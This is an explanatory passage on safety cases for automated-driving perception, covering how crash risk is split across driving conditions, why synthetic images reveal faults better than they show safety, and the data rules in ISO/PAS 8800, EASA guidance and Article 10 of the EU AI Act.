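Developers present their evidence in a safety case, a documented argument that connects each hazard to the requirements meant to control it, and those requirements to test results. ISO 26262 is based on the assumption that sufficiently rigorous development reduces the risk to an acceptable level. Salay and Czarnecki note that the standard does not focus on measuring a program's error rate. Under that approach, generating pictures from a partial specification can count as a development measure even if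 nobody uses the pictures to prove a low error rate.

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) proposes a safety case whose main claim is an upper limit on the probability of a crash caused by a perception error. It divides this risk by driving situation and by the pattern of errors that would be dangerous in each situation, such as missing an oncoming car for several frames while waiting to turn left, and then by conditions that affect perception. All the steps between these claims are deductions, and only the most detailed claims rest on test results.

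In simplified form, the probability of a dangerous pattern of errors is

P(error) = Σ_c P(c) × P(error | c)

where c is a condition such as clear weather or heavy snow. If heavy snow makes up 1% of driving and the pattern occurs at most 0.1% of the time in it, snow adds at most 0.001 percentage points to the total. Without any evidence about heavy snow, the engineers would have to assume that the pattern always occurs there, which adds a full percentage point, or keep the car off the road.

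Generated data can't show how common heavy snow is, because a generator makes as much snow as its users request. That figure has to come from weather records or real driving. A test on generated snow gives an estimate of P(error | c), the detector's error rate in heavy snow, but using the estimate as an upper limit assumes that generated and real snow affect the detector in the same way. A certificate from a verification program depends on a similar assumption. The safety case should state the assumption as a separate claim and support it with real pictures.

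Generated pictures are much better at revealing danger than at showing safety. If a detector misses a child in a generated picture, a person can check whether the child is plainly visible and the snow is plausible. If so, the engineers have probably found a real fault, even if the generator makes mistakes elsewhere, and they can try to reproduce it with a staged photograph. This use avoids most of the problems with coverage and labels because even one convincing failure needs an explanation.

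Official guidance has begun to cover data. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, calls for an assurance argument and defines a life cycle for data sets, from requirements to maintenance. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants to show that their data are complete and representative of the conditions of use. The agency also asks for separate training and test data, and a company that drew both from one generator would struggle to show that they were independent.

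Article 10 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the training, validation and test data of high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for their purpose. Developers must also consider where the data came from, what they assume the data represent and what is missing. The article does not forbid synthetic data. It mentions them only in a privacy rule that lets developers use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be good enough.

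Article 10 does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which the EU regulates under separate laws, but the European Commission must take its requirements into account when writing certain rules under those laws. A carmaker that had to meet the same standard would need to show that its generated snow was sufficiently representative of real snow, which would be hard to do without collecting data in real snow.
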